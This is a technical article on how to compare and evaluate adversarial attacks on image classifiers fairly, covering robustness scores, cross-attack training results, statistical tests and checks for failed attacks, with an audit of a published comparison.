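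The formula can also be used to calculate a model's average accuracy from its UAR. In the team's results, an undefended ResNet-50 has a UAR of 2.7 for L∞ and 24.9 for the elastic warp. The ATA values for L∞ add up to 362.8, so the network's six accuracies add up to about 9.8, an average of 1.6%. Under the elastic warp, the average is 16.7%.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, proposed a similar score, the competitiveness ratio, which divides at each size before averaging. On the invented elastic figures it gives 44 instead of 53, because large sizes, where the model does worst, count as much as small ones. They tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and every model did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reported that the highest worst-case accuracy was 3.3%. The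 "best available defence" therefore has to be a different network for each attack.

### What the 48 models showed

The 2019 team trained a model for each of the eight attacks at each of the six sizes, 48 in all, and tested each one against all eight attacks. The training attacks targeted a random wrong label and ran for 10 steps, or 30 for the elastic warp, while the test attacks ran for 200 steps.

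Models trained against L∞ scored well on L∞ and poorly on attacks unlike it. As the perturbation size used in training rose to 4, the L∞ score and the average score on the six attacks other than L∞ and L2 both rose. From 8 upwards, the L∞ score kept rising but the average fell, so testing only on L∞ would have missed the decline.

Training against other attacks also transferred poorly. A model trained against the elastic warp at size 8 scored 91 on that attack and 31 on L∞. L2 training did best on the six other attacks, with an average score of 50.7, compared with 14.0 for an undefended model. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation and raised that average to only 50.9, although the model scored 81.5 on L∞ and 87.9 on L2.

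OpenAI warns that testing too narrow a range of perturbation sizes can reverse such conclusions. Hardening a model against L∞ attacks at first made it more robust to L1 attacks too, but hardening it further made it less robust to them.

### The 2023 revision

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) replaced UAR with a new score, UA2, when they revised *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* in October 2023. UA2 is a plain average of a model's accuracy under eight attacks, at distortion levels that the team chose. Unlike UAR, it does not divide by ATA. Four of the earlier attacks remain (JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor), and the four new ones imitate wood grain, digital glitches, kaleidoscope patterns and pixelation.

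The team checked the medium level, which the main results use, with human raters. The raters labelled 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of the clean ones. Their accuracy was much lower on the glitch images, at 80.2%, so the eight attacks are not equally difficult for people.

Without ATA, a single attack can determine a ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training, and ResNet-50s trained against the two have UA2 scores of 13.9 and 10.0. The whole gap comes from the JPEG attack, under which the L2-trained network kept 39.7% accuracy and the L∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L∞-trained network averages 10.4%, slightly above the L2-trained network's 10.2%. The recommendation may still be right, since the 2019 results also favoured L2 training, but these two UA2 scores are weak support for it.

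### Equal strength by construction

Matching by effect lets evaluators compare defences across attacks that have no common distance measure. It cannot show which attack is stronger, because the budgets were chosen to make the attacks equally strong. If an evaluator picks a warp limit and an L∞ budget that each reduce the best defence to 67% accuracy, a finding that the two attacks do equal damage to well-defended networks only reflects how the budgets were chosen.

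ATA can rank attacks if their budgets are set by some other measure. Dai and colleagues suggest defining an attack's strength as the lowest error that any model achieves against it. If viewers notice two attacks equally often, the one with the lower ATA is harder to defend against. The error rates that Laidlaw and colleagues measured at matched visibility approximate this comparison, since they tested each attack on a network trained to resist it.

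The scale also changes as research advances. A better way of training against warps would raise ATA, so every warp limit would count as a weaker attack even though the images had not changed. A poor search for adversarial warps would also raise ATA, and the calibration would then give the warp a larger budget.

### How the ranking depends on the target model

An evaluator who has fixed the budgets still has to choose which network to attack. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture against different attacks and tested them on 1,000 images. The L∞ budget was 4/255 and the L1 budget was 2,000/255, or about 7.8. Rotations went up to 30° and shifts up to 3 pixels. The table shows accuracy in percent. The two approximate figures were calculated from averages in the paper.

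| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | L1 | Rotation + shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| L∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | about 9 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | – |
| Rotation + shift | – | 0.0 | – | about 83 |
| L∞ and L1 | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | – |

By ATA, the L∞ and L1 budgets are nearly equal, since the networks trained against them keep 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy under attack. Yet on the L∞-trained network, the L1 attack succeeds on 82% of the correctly classified images and the L∞ attack on only 23%. On the L1-trained network, the L1 attack succeeds on 27% and the L∞ attack on 41%. The two attacks tie on the undefended network and differ by about three points on the network trained on both, which is a small gap for 1,000 images. Comparing L∞ with rotations and shifts shows an even sharper reversal.

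Tramèr and Boneh also proved that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In their model problem, each input has one strong feature, usually equal to the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each slightly correlated with the label. With 10,000 weak features that have a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, the sign of their sum matches the label 98% of the time. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift the mean of every weak feature to −0.02 times the label but can hardly change the strong feature, while an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can hardly change the sum.

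An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features lean towards −1 could be a +1 input altered by the L∞ attacker or a −1 input altered by the L1 attacker. The two cases look identical, so a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks can therefore add up to at most 100%, which is no better than guessing on average. A similar theorem covers L∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts, because rotations and shifts can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. Real images are more complicated, and the network trained on both L∞ and L1 attacks is fairly resistant to both on CIFAR-10.

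The most effective search method can also depend on the target model. On an MNIST network trained against L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, PGD with an L2 budget of 2 left 78.1% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions and not its gradients, left 14.0%. On a network trained against L2 perturbations, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 74.7% accuracy against the Boundary Attack's 81.7%. Judged by PGD alone, the L∞-trained network would seem more resistant to L2 attacks than the L2-trained network. When Tramèr and Boneh counted an image as an error if any of their L2 attacks succeeded, accuracy was 11.3% for the L∞-trained network and 71.8% for the L2-trained network.

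They traced this to the first layer of the L∞-trained network, which is largely insensitive to pixel values below 0.3. Raising a black pixel past 0.3 can change the output, but the gradient at black is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow toward that change. A comparison across several target models therefore needs a gradient-free attack on each model as a check. The same problem would distort ATA, because a network that masks its gradients without being robust could be mistaken for the best defence.

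The ranking of attacks also reverses between recent networks. In Kaufmann and colleagues' results, ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had no adversarial training, kept 0.0% accuracy under the JPEG attack and 16.1% under the kaleidoscope attack. A vision transformer trained against L∞ attacks kept 52.6% under JPEG and 8.1% under kaleidoscope.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, used L∞, L2, L1, PPGD and 17 other attacks, including warps, weather effects and colour changes. They kept the customary norm budgets and adjusted the other budgets until most attacks left a single L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network with between 20% and 60% accuracy. Unlike ATA, this method calibrates every attack on the same network, so it gives little information about how the attacks compare on other networks.

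On that network, the three norm attacks left an average accuracy of 31.1% and the other 18 left 35.9%. Wang and colleagues then trained the network further on all 21 attacks, using six schemes. Under every scheme, the norm attacks became the weaker group, leaving accuracy at 52.9% to 54.0%, compared with 48.5% to 50.7% for the others. Training gave each norm attack six times the weight of any other attack, which probably contributed to the reversal.

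They also trained the network briefly on one attack at a time. Training on norm attacks improved accuracy under most of the other attacks, but training on most of the others reduced accuracy under norm attacks. A network trained against one kind of attack can therefore do better against that kind without doing equally badly against all the others.

### Which models to include

Comparing types of attack requires at least an undefended network, one network trained against each type, and one trained against several, all with the same architecture. Jordan and colleagues follow this pattern in their cross-tests of pixel changes and warps.

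The undefended network shows how the attacks perform against a model that wasn't prepared for any of them. It often fails completely at the usual perturbation budgets, so the useful result is the smallest perturbation size at which each attack succeeds.

The ATA values come from networks trained against a single kind of attack. These networks also show reversals like the one between L∞ and L1. For ranking two attacks, the most neutral of these networks are the ones trained against a third kind of attack, although training against L∞ may still help more against L2 than against a warp.

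The network trained against several kinds of attack represents a defender who expects all of them. Its results depend on how often each attack appeared in training, so the evaluator has to report those proportions along with the budgets. If one attack leaves lower accuracy than another on every network in the set, the choice of network probably doesn't explain the ranking. If the ranking changes between networks, the evaluator can only say which attack is stronger against each defence.

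## Carrying out and checking a comparison across all six kinds

Comparing all six kinds of attack takes more planning than comparing two pixel attacks, because a patch or a warp may have no setting that matches the size of a pixel attack's perturbation. The order of the steps also matters, because an evaluator who chooses the perturbation size after seeing the results can often choose which attack wins.

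### The procedure

1. Write down the question and the attacker: what the attacker may change, what they know about the network, and whether any wrong label will do. If DeepFool is one of the attacks, any wrong label has to do, because DeepFool cannot aim at a chosen one, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out.
2. Choose a primary dissimilarity measure and a second one with different weaknesses, such as L2 and LPIPS. Choose the values at which to read the curves too.
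3. Fix the networks and the images. For each network, test every attack on the same images, all of which the network classifies correctly. Set other images aside for tuning and for computing the universal perturbation.
4. Tune each attack on the set-aside images under one query cap, then freeze its settings.
5. Sweep each attack's own setting on the test images: ε for FGSM, PGD and the universal perturbation, width for the patch, and displacement for the warp. A minimum-distortion attack needs only one run.
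6. Measure every finished image under both measures, after clipping and rounding, whether or not it fooled the network.
7. For each image, find the smallest size at which the attack succeeded, and plot the share of images below each size. Do this separately for each measure, since the smallest L2 norm and the smallest LPIPS distance may come from different runs.
8. Read all the curves at the values chosen in step 2.

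Tuning can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) found that a learning rate wrong by a factor of ten made the Carlini-Wagner attack almost 50% worse. They tried up to 96 combinations of settings for that attack and only one for another, SparseFool. They seem to have picked the best combination using the same 1,000 images on which they reported results, which gives an attack with 96 combinations more chances to score well by luck. Choosing the settings on a separate set of images avoids this problem.

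Step 5 calls for rerunning the attack at each setting because trimming a finished perturbation can stop it from fooling the network. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* reports a test in which FMN found L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10 and the evaluators then clipped every change to at most 16/255. Only 3.8% of the images still fooled the network. When FMN searched within both limits from the start, about 92% did.

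The universal perturbation is an exception to step 7 because the attacker can't see each image and so can't choose the best ε for it. Each point on the universal perturbation's curve should use one δ for all images.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the attacker can edit an image file, knows the network, and wants any wrong label. The test set is 1,000 correctly classified photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and each attack can make at most 2,000 queries per image. The evaluator has decided to read the curves at an L2 norm of 6 and an LPIPS distance of 0.10. The patch attacker computes a new patch for each image and always puts it in the same corner. All the figures in the table are invented.

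| Attack | Setting swept | L2 norms of the finished images | Success at L2 ≤ 6 | Success at LPIPS ≤ 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε from 1 to 16 grey levels | 1.4 to 24 | 41% | 37% |
| PGD | L2 budget from 0.5 to 12 | 0.5 to 12 | 66% | 61% |
| Carlini-Wagner | none | 0.2 to 9 | 68% | 63% |
| Universal | ε from 2 to 16 grey levels | 2.8 to 24 | 8% | 6% |
| Patch | width from 20 to 80 pixels | 11 to 60 | not comparable | 72% |
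| Warp | displacement from 0.1 to 2 pixels | 1 to 30 | 22% | 70% |

The patch's smallest L2 norm is 11, so the formula in step 7 would give it a success rate of 0% at L2 ≤ 6. That would wrongly suggest that the evaluator had tried patches that small and they had failed. The accurate entry is "not comparable". The evaluator could add an 8-pixel patch, which would fit within the limit, but only if the attacker in step 1 might plausibly use one. If a sweep stops before reaching the target size, the last success rate is only a lower bound on the rate at that size.

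Carlini-Wagner, PGD, FGSM and the universal perturbation rank in the same order under L2 and LPIPS. The warp ranks fourth of five under L2 but beats all the pixel attacks under LPIPS, so the evaluator can't say whether it is stronger than PGD without a reason to prefer one measure. The patch's narrow lead under LPIPS is weak evidence, since LPIPS, like SSIM, averages over the whole image.

### Averaging and selection errors

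Averaging distance over only the successful images can make an attack that fails on hard images look better than it is, as in Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST. Suppose attack A succeeds on the 40 easiest of 100 images, with a mean L2 norm of 2.0. Attack B succeeds on the same 40 with a mean of 1.5 and on the other 60 with a mean of 6.0, so its overall mean is 4.2. A's mean is less than half of B's, although B uses smaller perturbations on the easy images and is the only attack that succeeds on the hard ones.

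One remedy is to compare distances only on images that both attacks fool, as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* does for LPIPS. Here that gives 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, but it leaves out the 60 hard images. Another is to include every image and count failures as infinite when taking the median. B's median is then about 6, and A has no finite median because it fooled fewer than half the images. Brendel and colleagues left the entry blank when an attack found too few adversarial examples for a median.

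Two attacks with the same mean perturbation size are not equally matched if their sizes are spread differently around that mean. Suppose two attacks each fool 80 of 100 images with a mean L2 norm of 6. Attack A needs a norm of 5 on half of those images and 7 on the other half, while attack B needs 2 and 10. If the norm is limited to 4, A fools none and B fools 40. If the limit is 8, A fools 80 and B still fools 40.

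LPIPS distances can vary widely among images attacked at the same L∞ budget. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has a mean LPIPS distance of 0.24 at an L∞ budget of 16/255, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, about a sixth of the images are below 0.11 and another sixth are above 0.37.

Mixing goals can create a gap between attacks that are nearly equal. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Brendel and colleagues measured these median L2 norms:

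| Attack | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| DDN | 0.73 | 1.19 |

Comparing untargeted DDN with targeted Carlini-Wagner would make DDN's perturbations look 39% smaller. When both attacks have the same goal, the difference is at most 3%. The goal matters even more on an undefended ImageNet network, where the Carlini-Wagner median rises from 0.14 for untargeted attacks to 0.44 for targeted ones. Carlini and colleagues add that targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run. An evaluator can count this as an untargeted attack if its query count includes all the runs.

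Counting images the network already misclassifies as successes also makes attacks look more alike. If a network gets 800 of 1,000 images right, attacks that succeed on 10% and 20% of those 800 appear to have success rates of 28% and 36%.

The choice of images can also reverse a ranking. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) describes a benchmark that tested attacks on a defended network using only images that had already fooled an undefended one. A single-step attack aimed at the least likely label succeeded on 39% of 134 images (about 52), and its iterative version on 16.3% of 1,000 (about 163). If the 866 images left out of the single-step test count as failures, that attack's rate falls to 5.2%, below the iterative version's.

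### Confidence intervals and paired tests

A success rate measured on 1,000 images is an estimate of the rate on all similar images. For a measured rate p on n images, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

In the worked example, this gives 65.0% to 70.8% for Carlini-Wagner at L2 ≤ 6 and 63.0% to 68.9% for PGD. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on guardrails for language models, prefers Wilson intervals because the usual normal approximation is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on none of 100 images, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

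Carlini-Wagner and PGD ran on the same images, so McNemar's test is a better guide than their overlapping intervals. The exact version of the test assumes that each image on which only one attack succeeds is equally likely to favor either attack. If Carlini-Wagner alone fools the model on 32 images and PGD alone fools it on 12, the chance of a split at least this uneven among the 44 images is 0.4%. The two-point lead is then probably real, though small.

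Five comparable attacks make ten pairs, and ten tests at the 5% level are fairly likely to produce at least one false alarm. The Holm–Bonferroni correction sorts the ten probabilities and compares the smallest with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Nine of the pairs differ by at least 14 points, so their probabilities are far smaller than the 0.4% for Carlini-Wagner and PGD. That pair therefore comes last, and its probability only has to be below 5%.

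Repeated runs on the same images should not be counted as separate trials. *ARMOR++* (2026), which tests attacks on deepfake detectors, ran each method with three random seeds, took the majority result for each image, and based its intervals on the number of images. Treating three runs on 713 images as 2,139 separate trials would have made the intervals about 1.7 times narrower without adding any images. Variation between runs should be reported separately. Carlini ran the FGSM code from the DEEPSEC benchmark 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so gaps of nearly ten points between two single runs would be common.

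For median distances, the paired bootstrap serves a similar purpose to McNemar's test. It draws images at random with replacement, keeps both attacks' results for each image together, and recomputes the difference between the medians. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form a 95% confidence interval.

### Signs that the attack failed

A low success rate can mean that the network resisted or that the search went wrong. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks, starting with an attack that has no size limit. It should reach 100%, but the check needs adjusting for some kinds of attack:

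- An unlimited universal perturbation can turn every image into the same picture, to which the network gives one label. On ten equally common classes, this guarantees a success rate of only about 90%.
- A patch can grow until it covers the whole image, so it should reach 100%.
- A warp can take every pixel from the same point and leave a flat colour, which should fool the network on nearly every photograph.
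- A rotation leaves the object visible, so a rate below 100% need not mean that the search failed.

Some claims of robustness cannot be true. An L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey, so at that budget no network can do better than guessing.

An iterative attack should also beat a single-step one. If it doesn't, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step and trying smaller steps. Another check is to double the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the original run was too short.

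Finally, success should not fall as the budget grows. The curves from step 7 can't show a fall, because an image that counts as fooled at one size also counts at every larger size. The evaluator has to plot each run's own success rate. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), FGSM's success on one ImageNet network fell at large ε, while the iterative attacks soon reached 100%. FGSM's success fell in that case because the attack relies on a straight-line approximation.

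Recent attacks can fail this way too. On ImageNet, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* reports a success rate of 88.7% for APGD under an L1 budget alone, and 92.7% with an added cap of 64/255 on the change to any value. Every perturbation allowed under the cap was also allowed without it, so the search without the cap must have missed some successful ones. Keeping the best of five runs narrowed the gap from 4 points to 2.

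Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such checks into six automatic tests.

| Problem | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Treat the faulty part of the network as if it left its input unchanged when computing gradients |
| Noisy gradient | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | Average the gradient over many random samples |
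| Faulty code | The final image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Keep the best image |
| Search too short | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The image fools a simplified copy of the network but not the network itself | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Search stuck | An attack with no size limit fails | Change the loss function |

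The first two tests come before the full attack and need only a few images. The next three follow the attack, and the last one is for attacks that still fail for no known reason.

Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to published defences, using 100 images for each. One defence, an ensemble of networks, had a robust accuracy of 48% under PGD with ten steps. The tests indicated that ten steps were too few, and accuracy fell to 0% with 100 steps. An adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 48% with 100 steps and triggered none of the tests.

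They also ran two versions of APGD on six other published defences. With no limit on perturbation size, both versions failed on at least two of ten images for every defence. Pintor and colleagues call all six robustness evaluations unreliable. That may be too strong, because a search that gets stuck far from the original image may still have worked well within 8/255. The failures are still a good reason to try a different attack before believing the reported accuracy.

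### An audit of a published comparison

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, compared seven attacks on four undefended ImageNet networks. They argued that a success rate does not measure how badly the network goes wrong, and proposed measuring how far the original label falls in the network's ranking. For each K up to 100, they computed the share of images whose original label dropped out of the top K, then took the area under that curve. A larger area means a more damaging attack. The table gives these areas, with each attack's limit and goal added.

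| Attack | L∞ limit (0–255 scale) | Goal | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10 | Any wrong label | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| BIM | 10 | Least likely label | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PGD | 10 | Any wrong label | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| DeepFool | none | Any wrong label | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Carlini-Wagner | none | Push the original label down | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
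| Universal | 10 | Any wrong label | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Universal, computed without images | 10 | Any wrong label | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The test used 10,000 correctly classified images, so existing errors don't inflate the scores and sampling error is small. The main problem is that FGSM's perturbations were probably about 40 times as large as DeepFool's on GoogLeNet. Mopuri and colleagues report no measured distances, so this estimate relies on other papers. FGSM at ε = 10 can have an L2 norm of up to 3,880, or about 8% of the norm of an average ImageNet image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured DeepFool's average perturbation on GoogLeNet at 0.19% of the image's norm.

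The score also penalises DeepFool for stopping once the label changes, which usually leaves the original label ranked second. DeepFool's area would be close to zero even if it fooled the network on every image.

For the Carlini-Wagner attack, Mopuri and colleagues acknowledge the missing limit and say they chose a version whose average perturbation was comparable to the others, but they give no figures to support this. They also found that a higher learning rate raised the attack's scores and distorted the images more, so 0.02 depends on the learning rate used. That rate is unclear, because they state in the supplement both that they chose 0.1 and that the main results use default values.

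PGD's lead over the other attacks with an L∞ limit of 10 is more believable, since it holds on all four networks. But the BIM attack had to target the least likely label, the universal attacks couldn't adapt to each image, and the paper gives no query counts. The results don't support a general claim that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner do less damage than PGD, because PGD might have changed few labels at DeepFool's perturbation size.

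A fairer test would sweep ε for PGD and the confidence margin κ for Carlini-Wagner, measure each image's perturbation in both L2 and L∞, and plot how far the original label falls against perturbation size. DeepFool has no setting that pushes an image well past the boundary, so its entry at larger sizes should be marked "not comparable".
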